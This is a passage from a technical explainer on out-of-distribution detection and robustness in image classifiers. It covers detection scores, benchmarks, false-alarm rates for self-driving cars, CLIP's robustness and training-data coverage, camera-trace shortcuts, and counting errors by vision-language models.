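| Logits for cat, chicken, dog | 1.0, 2.2, 0.3 | −9.0, −7.8, −9.7 |
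| Sum of exponentials | 13.09 | 0.00059 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Energy | −2.57 | 7.43 |

No confidence threshold can separate these two pictures, but any energy threshold between −2.57 and 7.43 can. The logarithm of the confidence equals the energy plus the largest logit (for the chicken, −2.57 + 2.2 = −0.37, and $e^{-0.37}$ is 0.69). Unlike confidence, energy reflects the overall size of the logits, which tends to be greater for familiar pictures.

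The hydrant example is invented, but Liu and colleagues report a real one. A CIFAR-10 network had a confidence of 1.0 for a familiar picture and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, while the energies were further apart, at −11.19 and −7.11. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, a detector using confidence missed 51% of the unfamiliar pictures across six collections, and one using energy missed 33%. Energy fails when an unfamiliar picture strongly activates the features of a known class, because the largest logit is then high and the energy is low, as it would be for a familiar picture. Scaling up an input, as in the theorem about ReLU networks, can have the same effect.

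The third score ignores the logits and measures distance between features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, take the feature values $h(x)$ from the last layer but one. For each class $c$, they average the features of its $N_c$ training pictures to get a centre $\hat\mu_c$. They also compute a matrix $\hat\Sigma$ that records how features vary around these centres, pooled over all $N$ training pictures:

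$$\hat\mu_c=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}h(x_i),\qquad \hat\Sigma=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\bigl(h(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\bigr)\bigl(h(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\bigr)^{\top}$$

The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centre:

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x)=\min_c\ \bigl(h(x)-\hat\mu_c\bigr)^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}\bigl(h(x)-\hat\mu_c\bigr)$$

The inverse matrix gives more weight to deviations in features that normally vary little. For uncorrelated features, a deviation of 2 adds 1 to the score when the feature's standard deviation is 2, and 16 when it is 0.5.

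In one test, Lee and colleagues tried a CIFAR-10 network on pictures of house numbers, with the threshold set to pass 95% of familiar pictures. The detector caught 32% of the house numbers using confidence and 55% using the distance defined above. It caught 96% when they also combined distances from several layers and slightly altered each picture before scoring it. The basic distance did much worse on harder data, discussed below.

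### Training on examples of the unfamiliar

Another approach is to show the network some unfamiliar pictures during training. In outlier exposure, engineers add a second term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{familiar}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{outlier}}$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The second is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability on the outlier pictures, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. Hein and colleagues' training on noise, described in the previous section, was a version of this. Liu and colleagues instead penalise the network if a familiar picture has energy above one margin or an outlier has energy below another.

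Training on outliers cut the share of unfamiliar pictures missed on the same CIFAR-10 tests to 9% with outlier exposure and 3% with energy training. The outliers came from a huge collection of pictures scraped from the web, and the researchers had removed any that also appeared in CIFAR.

The difficulty is choosing the outliers. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the best solution to the energy training problem is equivalent to a classifier that separates the familiar pictures from the outliers used in training. The training objective does not cover any other kind of picture. Consistent with this, *OpenOOD v1.5* found that outliers helped mainly when they resembled the test pictures. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure was the best method for unfamiliar classes close to its outliers, but several methods that used no outliers did better on more distant classes.

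Li and colleagues tried the most direct method, adding "anything else" to the list of classes. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. Li and colleagues consider this approach unrealistic in settings such as autonomous driving, because the unfamiliar inputs are different each time.

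Outlier exposure can also make a network less accurate on altered pictures of known classes. Li and colleagues found that it lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on such pictures by more than 10%. Training a network to be unsure about a wide range of pictures apparently makes it worse at recognising, for example, a car in fog.

### Detection with words

A vision-language model (VLM) can classify pictures using class names in place of trained outputs. CLIP, an early VLM from OpenAI, converts pictures and phrases into lists of numbers that it can compare. Engineers give it the names of the classes, and it picks the name that best matches the picture. A softmax over the match scores gives a confidence, so the MSP method works as before.

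In *OpenOOD v1.5*, CLIP used this way was substantially better than a network trained on ImageNet at detecting pictures very different from the known classes, but results were mixed for pictures similar to those classes. The comparison is slightly unfair, because CLIP's training pictures probably included many of the objects that count as unfamiliar because they are outside the known classes.

Words also make it easy to describe what is outside the list. A method called NegLabel adds negative labels, which name things outside every known class. If "fire hydrant" matches a picture better than "cat", "chicken" and "dog" do, the detector flags the picture as unfamiliar. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tests this method with eight VLMs, using negative labels that a GPT model generated as close relatives of each known class. Generating labels takes much less effort than collecting outlier pictures, but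 the method still needs a label that matches the unfamiliar object. A pickup being towed backwards at an angle, for example, may still match "pickup" well.

### How well the scores work

One of the two measures used in most comparisons is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. In the experiment with digits and noise, the AUROC was 90%.

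In *OpenOOD v1.5*, the false-positive rate at 95% detection, or FPR@95, is the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. Many other works, including those of Liu and Li, use the same name for the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector misses when its threshold lets 95% of familiar ones pass. Readers therefore have to check which definition a paper uses.

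*OpenOOD v1.5* divides unfamiliar classes into near and far. For ImageNet, the near ones include 49,000 pictures from 980 other categories in the larger collection that ImageNet comes from. The far ones include close-up textures and wildlife photographs. The paper bases this division on how hard the pictures were for detectors, so worse results on near pictures are expected.

The table gives results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) provides the Mahalanobis false-alarm figure, and *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) provides the other false-alarm figures and the last two rows. GEN is a newer score based on how evenly the probabilities are spread, and PLUS is a second signal added to an existing score.

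| Score | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | False alarms when catching 95% of far pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.0% | 85.2% | 51.5% |
| Energy | 75.9% | 89.5% | 38.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.4% | 74.3% | 62.9% |
| GEN | 76.9% | 89.8% | 35.6% |
| GEN with PLUS | 81.1% | 92.9% | 28.2% |

On near classes, the energy score was no better than plain confidence, and the distance score was barely better than guessing. Even GEN with PLUS, when set to catch 95% of pictures from near classes, also flagged 62% of familiar pictures, which would be too many for most applications.

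No method performs best in every setting, and results depend on the classifier as well as the score. ASH, which deletes most of the values in a late layer before scoring, reached an AUROC of 95.7% on far classes with ResNet-50 but did much worse on vision transformers. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) reports that GEN with ConvNeXt-B, a newer network, averages about 85% on near classes and 94% on far ones.

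*Fi-ImageNet-1k* tested 21 detectors with EVA02-L, an even stronger network. The best AUROC was 92.7% on SSB-hard, the set of 49,000 near pictures, but only 84.2% on 655 new test pictures from ImageNet's own validation set.

One possible reason for this drop is that familiar and unfamiliar test pictures usually come from different collections, which may differ in camera, framing or compression. A detector can then score well by recognising which collection a picture comes from. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* traces one reported improvement in detection to this shortcut, which is similar to the hospital's metal token in the X-rays. Using pictures from within ImageNet makes the shortcut harder to exploit. Another possible reason for the drop is that the 655 pictures are more difficult.

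The benchmarks also contain pictures wrongly labeled as unfamiliar. The paper that introduced NINCO, another of the near sets, checked 400 pictures from SSB-hard and found that 192 of them, nearly half, contained an ImageNet object. When these were removed, the best AUROC rose from 92.7% to 94.4%, so the mistakes had made EVA02-L's detectors look slightly worse than they were.

A detector on the road will also meet known objects that look different because of weather or lighting. *OpenOOD v1.5* tests this by adding damaged, restyled and newly collected pictures of known classes to the familiar ones. With these added, the AUROC of MSP fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on near unfamiliar classes and from 85.2% to 72.3% on far ones. *OpenOOD v1.5* counts an alarm on a blurred dog as an error because the picture still shows a dog. But the classifier labelled only 54% of these familiar pictures correctly,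 which means many of the alarms would have been useful warnings.

### Unexpected objects on the road

The benchmarks so far test whether a whole image is unfamiliar. A car's detector needs to locate the unfamiliar part of a scene, since a sofa in the car's lane matters more than one on the pavement.

SegmentMeIfYouCan, a 2021 benchmark, tests detectors that score every pixel in a photograph. One of its two sets contains 100 pictures with unusual objects anywhere in the scene, and the other has obstacles on the road ahead. The benchmark measures how well the scores separate unusual pixels from ordinary ones, and whether the detector finds each object as a connected region. The second measure is important because a large object can contain a hundred times as many pixels as a small one, so a detector that misses every small obstacle may still classify most pixels correctly.

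CODA, a 2022 dataset for testing object detectors, contains 1,500 real driving scenes with an average of four unusual objects each. The objects come from more than 30 categories. Detectors trained on ordinary driving datasets had an average recall of at most 12.8%. Recall is the share of marked objects that a detector finds, averaged here over stricter and looser rules for how closely its box must fit the object. None of the methods in this section can flag an object that the detector misses, because that object never gets a score.

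The newest of these collections, *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025), uses lidar, which measures shapes with laser pulses. It contains 72 driving sequences recorded with a 128-beam lidar and eight cameras. Two sequences without anomalies are for training, 19 for validation and 51 for testing. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), the researchers placed some of the unusual objects in a controlled area, where they drove slowly, and came across others on public roads. The objects include buckets, chairs and surfboards.

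Every lidar point has one of three labels: inlier, for things expected on a road; anomaly; or unlabelled, for things the scoring ignores. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes the scoring, which covers both single points and whole objects.

*Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports the results of two simple baseline methods on the validation sequences. The better one, an ensemble of networks, had an AUROC of 90.9% but an average precision of only 6.9%. Precision is the share of flagged points that are anomalies, and average precision summarises it over all thresholds.

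The two numbers are compatible because anomalies are so rare. When the ensemble caught 95% of anomalous points, it also flagged 37% of ordinary ones. In a scan of 100,000 points, 100 of them anomalous, it would flag 95 anomalous points and about 37,000 ordinary ones.

It did no better with whole objects. It found 17.7% of the anomalies, and its recognition quality, a measure that also penalises false objects, was 9.1%:

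$$\text{recognition quality}=\frac{TP}{TP+\tfrac12 FP+\tfrac12 FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of anomalies found, $FP$ the number of false objects and $FN$ the number of anomalies missed. Together, the two percentages imply about 15 false objects for each anomaly found. These baselines adapt older methods, so their results show how hard the task was when STU appeared rather than how well the latest detectors do.

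### Why a model of familiar images is not enough

All the methods so far start from a classifier or a VLM. Another method trains a generative model on familiar pictures, uses it to estimate the probability density $p(x)$ of each new one, and flags those with a low density. This method can fail badly, even though it seems more principled. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) showed that models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs.

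One reason is that an input can have high density without being typical. Take a bell-shaped distribution in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 picture, where each coordinate has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest at the centre, where every coordinate is zero and the picture is completely uniform. But nearly all samples lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{3072}\approx 55$ from the centre, because thousands of small deviations add up, and they look nothing like the uniform picture.

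Researchers have responded by testing whether an input's density is typical, instead of whether it is high. Li and colleagues argue that "typical" can be defined in several ways, which lead to different detectors, and that the choice can be arbitrary.

They also have a more basic objection, which is that even a perfect density doesn't answer the question. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(\text{unfamiliar}\mid x)\ \propto\ \frac{p(x\mid \text{unfamiliar})}{p(x)}$$

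and a model of familiar pictures provides only the denominator. Their example has a single coordinate. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs flags whatever is far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of about 86%. A terrible model, centred far to the left, simply flags the largest values and gets 92%. It does better because the unfamiliar inputs happen to be on the right. If they were on the left, it would do much worse than guessing.

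### Whether detection can be learned at all

Without some restriction on what inputs may appear, no method trained only on familiar data can be guaranteed to approach the best possible detector as that data grows. Fang, Li and colleagues prove this in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022).

A detector for unfamiliar inputs has to accept some pictures it has never seen, or it would reject every new photograph of a familiar object, such as a cow. The unfamiliar inputs could all happen to be among the pictures it accepts. A stricter detector accepts fewer unseen pictures, but it also rejects more cows. The training data can't determine how strict the detector should be, because it contains no information about the unfamiliar inputs.

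The theorem leaves open the possibility that detection can work in practice. Fang and colleagues point out that the conditions for their negative results may not hold in some practical situations, and they prove that detection is learnable in some of those. Outlier exposure and negative labels can be seen as ways to supply the missing assumption, in which case their guarantee depends on how well that assumption matches what a car will meet.

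### The wrong-question critique

Li and colleagues argue that scores based on a classifier have another defect that no threshold can fix, because they do not measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. A confidence or energy score measures how unsure the network is about which known label to assign, and a distance score measures whether the input's features are unusual.

A network's confidence can differ from how familiar a picture is, so detectors based on confidence make errors in both directions. They can flag familiar pictures, because many ImageNet pictures contain several objects and the network is unsure which one to name. When Li and colleagues compared only these pictures with unfamiliar ones, confidence-type scores had an AUROC of about 60%. The detectors can also miss unfamiliar pictures. For example, networks were as certain about pictures of striped textures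 as about familiar pictures. Across 14 networks, detectors of this type missed over 60% of unfamiliar pictures on average when set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

To examine distance scores, one study trained a simple classifier to tell familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones by their features. A real detector couldn't be trained this way, because the unfamiliar pictures wouldn't be available in advance. The classifier still made mistakes on the harder sets, which suggests that the features of some unfamiliar pictures overlap with those of familiar ones. Much of the remaining error came from irrelevant features. Keeping only the directions that best separated a particular set of unfamiliar pictures raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 points on average, but the directions that helped with one set made detection worse on others.

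A detector can also score an input by how much the predictions of an ensemble's members differ, but this score is an unreliable measure of unfamiliarity. The predictions differ when the training data is consistent with several answers. As the training data grows, the predictions converge, even though the world contains as many unfamiliar objects as before.

A reasonable defence of these detectors is that they can work by measuring something that usually accompanies unfamiliarity, even if they don't measure unfamiliarity itself. A score that had little to do with unfamiliarity could not reach an AUROC of 95.7% on far classes. Li and colleagues accept that these methods sometimes get reasonable benchmark results, so the disagreement is mostly about how far to trust them on inputs that nobody has tested.

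Unfamiliarity also may not be the right thing for a car to detect. A car needs to detect when a label is likely to be wrong, which is close to Guérin and colleagues' idea of a model's scope. By that standard, uncertainty about a cluttered but familiar scene is a good reason for caution. But uncertainty gives no warning when the network mislabels an unfamiliar object with high confidence.

### When most alarms are false

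Suppose a detector does far better than those in the table, catching 95% of unfamiliar objects with false alarms on only 5% of familiar ones. If 1 object in 10,000 is unfamiliar, then a million objects include 100 unfamiliar ones, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises an alarm on 5% of the other 999,900, which is 49,995 false alarms. The probability that any given alarm is real is

$$P(\text{unfamiliar}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.95\times 0.0001}{0.95\times 0.0001+0.05\times 0.9999}\approx 0.0019$$

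or about 1 in 500. The AUROC would give no hint of this, because it doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar objects are. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned in 2016 that it is not ideal when one kind of input is much rarer than the other. With the 28% false-alarm rate of GEN with PLUS, only about 1 alarm in 3,000 would be real.

If a car passes 20 objects a minute, the better detector will give a false alarm about once a minute, but the car will meet an unfamiliar object only about once every eight hours. A car that braked on every alarm would be undrivable and would endanger the traffic behind it.

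For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.01% with no loss of detection. Raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate, but the detector then misses more unfamiliar objects. Another option is to require alarms in three successive camera frames. If errors in those frames were independent, this would cut the false-alarm rate to 0.0125% and still catch 86% of unfamiliar objects, so about 40% of alarms would be real. In practice, a familiar object that looks odd in one frame will usually look odd in the next, so the improvement would be much smaller.

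How a car should respond to an alarm depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. If 1 alarm in 500 is caused by an unfamiliar object, hard braking is worthwhile only if failing to brake for such an object is, on average, at least about 500 times as harmful as braking for nothing. That average includes the many unfamiliar objects that need no response, such as a strange sculpture beside the road. Slowing slightly or checking the lidar for something solid in the lane is much less disruptive than hard braking, so a car could do either on far weaker evidence.

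## Whether larger models and more data remove the weakness

OOD detection can warn that a classifier may be wrong, but it doesn't correct the label. Another approach is to train on so many kinds of images that few remain unfamiliar. Researchers disagree about how well this can work.

One view is that classifiers fail on kinds of pictures that are scarce in their training data. A classifier mislabels a cow on a beach because it was trained on few pictures of cows on beaches, and adding plenty of them would remove the error. The other view is that some errors will remain however much data is added, because classifiers learn by association. A larger dataset has spurious features of its own, and a classifier that relies on them will keep encountering pictures where they don't match the label.

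More varied training pictures should help under either view, so that result can't decide between them. If the coverage view is right, errors should also keep shrinking as collections grow, even on kinds of picture that nobody set out to collect. If the remainder view is right, accuracy should fall again whenever a kind of picture is missing from the training set, and classifiers should learn new shortcuts from very large collections. They should also make errors on pictures that contradict a strong association, even when the contradicting detail is plain to see.

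### Learning from captions

The best-known attempt to widen the training data is CLIP, the VLM from the previous section. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million pictures from the web, each paired with its accompanying text (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). They searched for text containing any of 500,000 words and phrases, and kept at most 20,000 pairs per word or phrase so that common subjects would not dominate.

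CLIP consists of two networks that the researchers train together. One turns a picture into a list of numbers $u$, the other turns a text into a list $v$ of the same length, and both lists are scaled to length 1. In a batch of $N$ pairs, the similarity between picture $i$ and text $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \tau\, u_i\cdot v_j$$

where $\tau$ is a scaling factor that the training also adjusts. The loss is

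$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

This is the cross-entropy from the first section, applied twice. The first term is small when each picture matches its own text better than it matches the other texts in the batch, and the second is small when each text matches its own picture best. A batch of 32,768 pairs has about a billion possible pairings, of which 32,768 are correct.

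Matching a picture to class names this way is called zero-shot classification, because the model needs no labelled examples of the task. Engineers often put each name into a short text, such as "a photo of a cow". The model can give a confident answer even when the similarities are close. Radford and colleagues let $\tau$ grow to 100. At that value, a cow text with $u\cdot v = 0.28$ scores three logits higher than a camel text with 0.25, which gives odds of about 20:1 for the cow.

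Used this way, CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50 without training on any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled pictures.

### A smaller loss under shift

Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on seven image collections that differ from ImageNet in natural ways, including ObjectNet's oddly placed household objects, black-and-white sketches, and artworks. A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet made five times as many mistakes on these collections as on ImageNet's own test pictures. Zero-shot CLIP models shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on these collections by up to 75%.

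Comparing such gaps fairly takes some care, because a model that is better on ImageNet is usually better on the other collections too. Researchers therefore fit a curve $\beta$ that predicts a model's accuracy under shift from its ImageNet accuracy, using only models trained on ImageNet. Effective robustness is what a model $f$ achieves beyond that prediction:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\bigl(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\bigr)$$

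Most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while CLIP models lose about 6. If a typical ImageNet model and a CLIP model both scored 75% on ImageNet, the first would score about 63% on ImageNetV2 and the second about 69%. This 6-point difference is CLIP's effective robustness.

Much of this advantage disappeared when Radford and colleagues adapted CLIP to ImageNet by keeping its features and training only a new last layer on ImageNet's labelled pictures. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4% on ImageNet, but fell by 4.7 points on artworks, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 2.8 on sketches. They asked whether the gain came from spurious correlations in ImageNet but had no confident answer. A shortcut would produce this pattern, because the features were unchanged and the new layer gave more weight to those that helped on ImageNet.

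They also warn that a zero-shot model can still rely on spurious correlations that appear in both its training pictures and the test, such as grass behind cows.

### Variety, language or size

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) separated five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training pictures, their variety, the use of text in training, the use of text at test time, and the loss function.

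Earlier work had already ruled out sheer number. When researchers trained on random subsets of a collection, accuracy changed but effective robustness did not.

To test the role of language, Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet pictures from the photo site Flickr. They trained one network on the pictures with this text, as CLIP does, and another on the same pictures with ordinary class labels. The two were about equally robust, and both were much less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. The networks trained on text were weak, reaching at most about 32% accuracy on ImageNet when trained on the captions alone, so language might still make a stronger model more robust.

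A second experiment did the opposite and removed nearly all the language from a varied collection. The researchers used 15 million Flickr pictures that were known to produce robust models with CLIP-style training. They first trained a network on the pictures alone. They then searched the captions for the names of ImageNet classes, which labelled 11% of the pictures, and trained the network to predict those labels. Its accuracy was 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted collections, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP. The two models had similar effective robustness.

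Rewording the class descriptions in over a hundred ways did not make CLIP more robust than its accuracy would predict, and neither did training on ImageNet with CLIP-like losses. Fang and colleagues conclude that the variety of the training pictures is the main cause of CLIP's robustness. Language helps indirectly, because web pictures already come with captions, so nobody has to label them.

Model size seems to matter less than one might expect. Fang and colleagues report that the CLIP researchers found it did not affect effective robustness. Larger models do make fewer mistakes on unfamiliar pictures, but only by about as much as their higher ordinary accuracy would predict. That improvement is still useful. *From What to How* (2025) identified over 220 cases in which CLIP responds strongly to the wrong thing, and larger versions of CLIP were consistently better at telling true members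 of a class from these distractors. CLIP resisted spurious visual features better than classifiers with an ordinary trained last layer. But it did worse with words printed in the picture and with ambiguous names such as "crane" (a bird or a machine), because learning from text had added ways to fail that a classifier with a fixed list of classes doesn't have.

### Taking the test pictures' neighbours out

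Training on more varied pictures may have taught CLIP more general features, or its training set may simply contain pictures like those in the tests. For example, sketches are unfamiliar to a network trained on ImageNet, but CLIP's training set probably includes many because they are common on the web.

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) tested the second explanation on LAION, an open collection similar to the one CLIP was trained on. The study used an existing CLIP model to measure how similar pictures were in content and style. About 3% of the sketches in the ImageNet-Sketch test had near duplicates in LAION, while only 0.04% had them in ImageNet. A CLIP model's accuracy also rose with similarity, from 35% on sketches with nothing much like them in LAION to as much as 69% on sketches with a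 copy there.

That is only a correlation, since unusual sketches may also be harder to recognise. The researchers therefore removed the similar pictures from LAION and trained again. For each test sketch, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet and deleted every LAION picture that was even more similar. This removed 8.3 million of 201 million pictures and left a collection as far from the test sketches as ImageNet is.

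Removing every close match from the training data lowered CLIP's accuracy on sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy on ordinary test images would be expected to score about 14% on sketches, so CLIP kept an advantage of about 30 points. A similar deletion lowered accuracy by about 3 points on artworks and hardly at all on ObjectNet. These results supported the coverage view, because they suggested that a large and varied collection teaches features that carry over to pictures unlike any in it.

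### Taking a whole style out

The deletion left millions of other sketches in the training set. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, the procedure removed similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of cats, chairs and much else. A year later, part of the same team removed the whole style. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) sorted LAION into photographs and "renditions", meaning sketches, paintings, clip art and other pictures with simplified textures. They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand and trained classifiers to sort the rest, setting them strictly enough that about 98% of the pictures in each group were sorted correctly. They found that at least 6.4% of the earlier study's cleaned collection, around 11 million pictures, were renditions.

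They then trained CLIP from scratch on three collections of about 57 million pictures each, and tested it on photographs and renditions from which they had also removed misfiled pictures:

| Training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random selection from LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

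Without renditions in the training set, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on photographs hardly changed. The strict sorting had also removed many pictures that were neither clearly photographs nor clearly renditions. The middle row shows that putting back renditions alone restored the accuracy, so the loss of those ambiguous pictures can't explain the drop.

The results of the two experiments differ but are compatible. CLIP can label a sketch of a dog without having seen a similar one, provided it has seen photographs of dogs and other sketches. It does much worse if it has seen photographs but no sketches. The 2024 paper presents its result as a direct challenge to the earlier conclusion, and its experiment is the stronger test of claims about new styles.

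Even the easier step can go wrong. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trained smaller CLIP models on photographs and several other styles, then tested them on classes they had never seen in the test style. Training on more styles helped considerably, but the models still did worse than one that had seen similar pictures. Clip art and paintings helped with sketches, while quick doodles and infographics helped little or did slight harm. Strangely, a model that had seen some classes in the test style did worse on the remaining classes than a model that had never seen the style. One possible reason is that when only certain classes appear as sketches in training, the model learns a shortcut and treats the sketch style itself as evidence for those classes.

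Once someone knows that a training set lacks a style, covering it can take relatively few images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that a model trained on many photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions than a model trained on few photographs.

### The price of rare things

Styles are few, but the things in the world are many, and most of them are rare in any collection. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) compares how often a concept occurs in the training pictures and their captions with how well models handle it. The comparison covers training sets of 3 million to 400 million pairs and 17 classification tests, as well as image search and image generation. As the title indicates, each equal step in performance takes a multiplication of the examples. If $n$ is the number of training pictures that contain a concept, the relation has the form

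$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\log_{10} n$$

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model recognises a concept 30% of the time after 100 examples and gains 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase in examples. It would then need 1,000 examples to reach 40%, 10,000 to reach 50% and 100,000 to reach 60%.

Collecting more of the web is an inefficient way to get the extra examples. A concept that occurs in one picture out of 10 million will occur about 40 times in a collection the size of CLIP's. Ten more points would take 4 billion pictures, and 20 more would take 40 billion. Searching for the concept by name is far more efficient, which is one reason Radford and colleagues began with a list of search terms. But this works only if someone has thought of the concept and it has a usual name, and neither is true of the pickup being towed backwards at an angle.

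Rare concepts may also be harder to classify for other reasons. Bird species and aircraft models, for example, are rarer than cats and dogs, and they also look more alike. Some of the trend across concepts could therefore be due to this difficulty rather than to frequency.

### Backgrounds still matter, though it is unclear how much

If variety cured shortcuts, CLIP would ignore the background. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested OpenAI's CLIP on Waterbirds, the collection of birds pasted onto scenes of water or land:

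| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbirds | 90.5% | 99.1% |

A water background made CLIP more likely to label either kind of bird a "waterbird". CLIP had not been trained on Waterbirds, so it must have learned the association from its web training data. Its worst-group accuracy was 70.1%, below the 74.9% that Roder and Schweighofer's network reached after training on Waterbirds with no remedy.

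Pasted pictures are artificial, and in 2024 Wang and colleagues published CounterAnimal, a dataset for testing whether the same effect occurs in real photographs. They sorted photographs of each animal into a "common" group with a usual background and a "counter" group with a less usual one, like the cow on grass and the cow on the beach. Every CLIP model they tested did better on the common group. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) replots their results and shows every gap above 5%.

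CounterAnimal uses real photographs, so, as with the camera traps, an animal in an unusual place may also be further away or facing another way. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* repeated the test with a method that separates the object from its surroundings before classifying it. The gaps for two strong models stayed at about 10% and 6%, so background alone can't have caused them. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the drops mainly to viewpoint, scale and confusion between similar species. Waterbirds is therefore better evidence that CLIP uses the background as a clue, while CounterAnimal mostly shows that web-scale training leaves some kind of gap between usual and unusual photographs.

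### Traces of the camera

Some shortcuts in large collections are invisible. A digital photograph contains faint traces of the camera's sensor and lens and of the software that compressed the file. An encoder, such as CLIP's picture network, is the part of a model that turns a picture into features. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) showed that the traces in photographs affect which pictures an encoder treats as similar.

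In August 2026, much the same team argued in *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) that encoders pick up camera traces because the traces correlate with what is in the picture. In the 40 million LAION pictures that still include their camera data, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, and photographs of birds and kitchens differ in exposure time.

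To test this, the researchers recompressed ImageNet's training pictures with 22 combinations of JPEG settings. They assigned one combination to each class and varied how often pictures of that class received it. As the association got stronger, the trained networks' features revealed the JPEG settings more clearly, and the networks' accuracy on ordinary test pictures fell. Their accuracy rose on test pictures recompressed with the same association, which confirms that they were using the compression to choose the label. The features also revealed more about resizing and the make of the camera, which the researchers had not manipulated.

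A second experiment used real camera data. The team drew three training sets of 6.4 million pictures from LAION, in which the link between subject and camera settings was weaker than usual, normal or stronger than usual. CLIP models trained on the set with the strongest link were the worst at recognising subjects. They were also tested on searching for a picture that shows the same subject as the query but comes from another type of camera. Their success depended more than the other models' on which type of camera had taken the wrong candidates.

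More data did not weaken this shortcut in the one comparison available. JPEG settings were slightly more closely tied to class in the full ImageNet, which has about 21,000 classes, than in the usual version with 1,000. Networks trained on the larger collection consistently encoded more information about how a picture had been taken and processed, and this information interfered more with their recognition of what the picture showed. The training recipes also differed a little, so the comparison does not fully separate the effect of dataset size from that of the recipe.

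These traces seem to weaken together, unlike the shortcuts in UrbanCars, where suppressing one strengthened another. When Stojnić and colleagues trained a small extra layer to hide JPEG settings, the encoders became less sensitive to other traces too. Blurring, recolouring and removing colour from pictures during training also worked, and raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on artworks from 34.5% to 37.7% and on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%. Some of that gain may be unrelated to cameras, since training on colourless pictures should help with black-and-white sketches anyway.

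### Four-eared rabbits and five-legged dogs

The best test of the remainder view is a picture of something familiar with one detail changed. In *CounterCount*, Gavrikov, Ghanem and Eldesokey (2026) showed 16 VLMs pairs of pictures, one ordinary and one with an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears, and asked them to count that part. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. When the models were wrong, they mostly gave the usual number. Fourteen of the 16 models were open-weight, so the average may understate what the best commercial models can do.

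The idea comes from Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, who tested five leading commercial VLMs of that year, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. On ordinary pictures, all five named the subject and gave the right count every time. On the altered ones, they averaged 17%:

| Altered picture | Accuracy |
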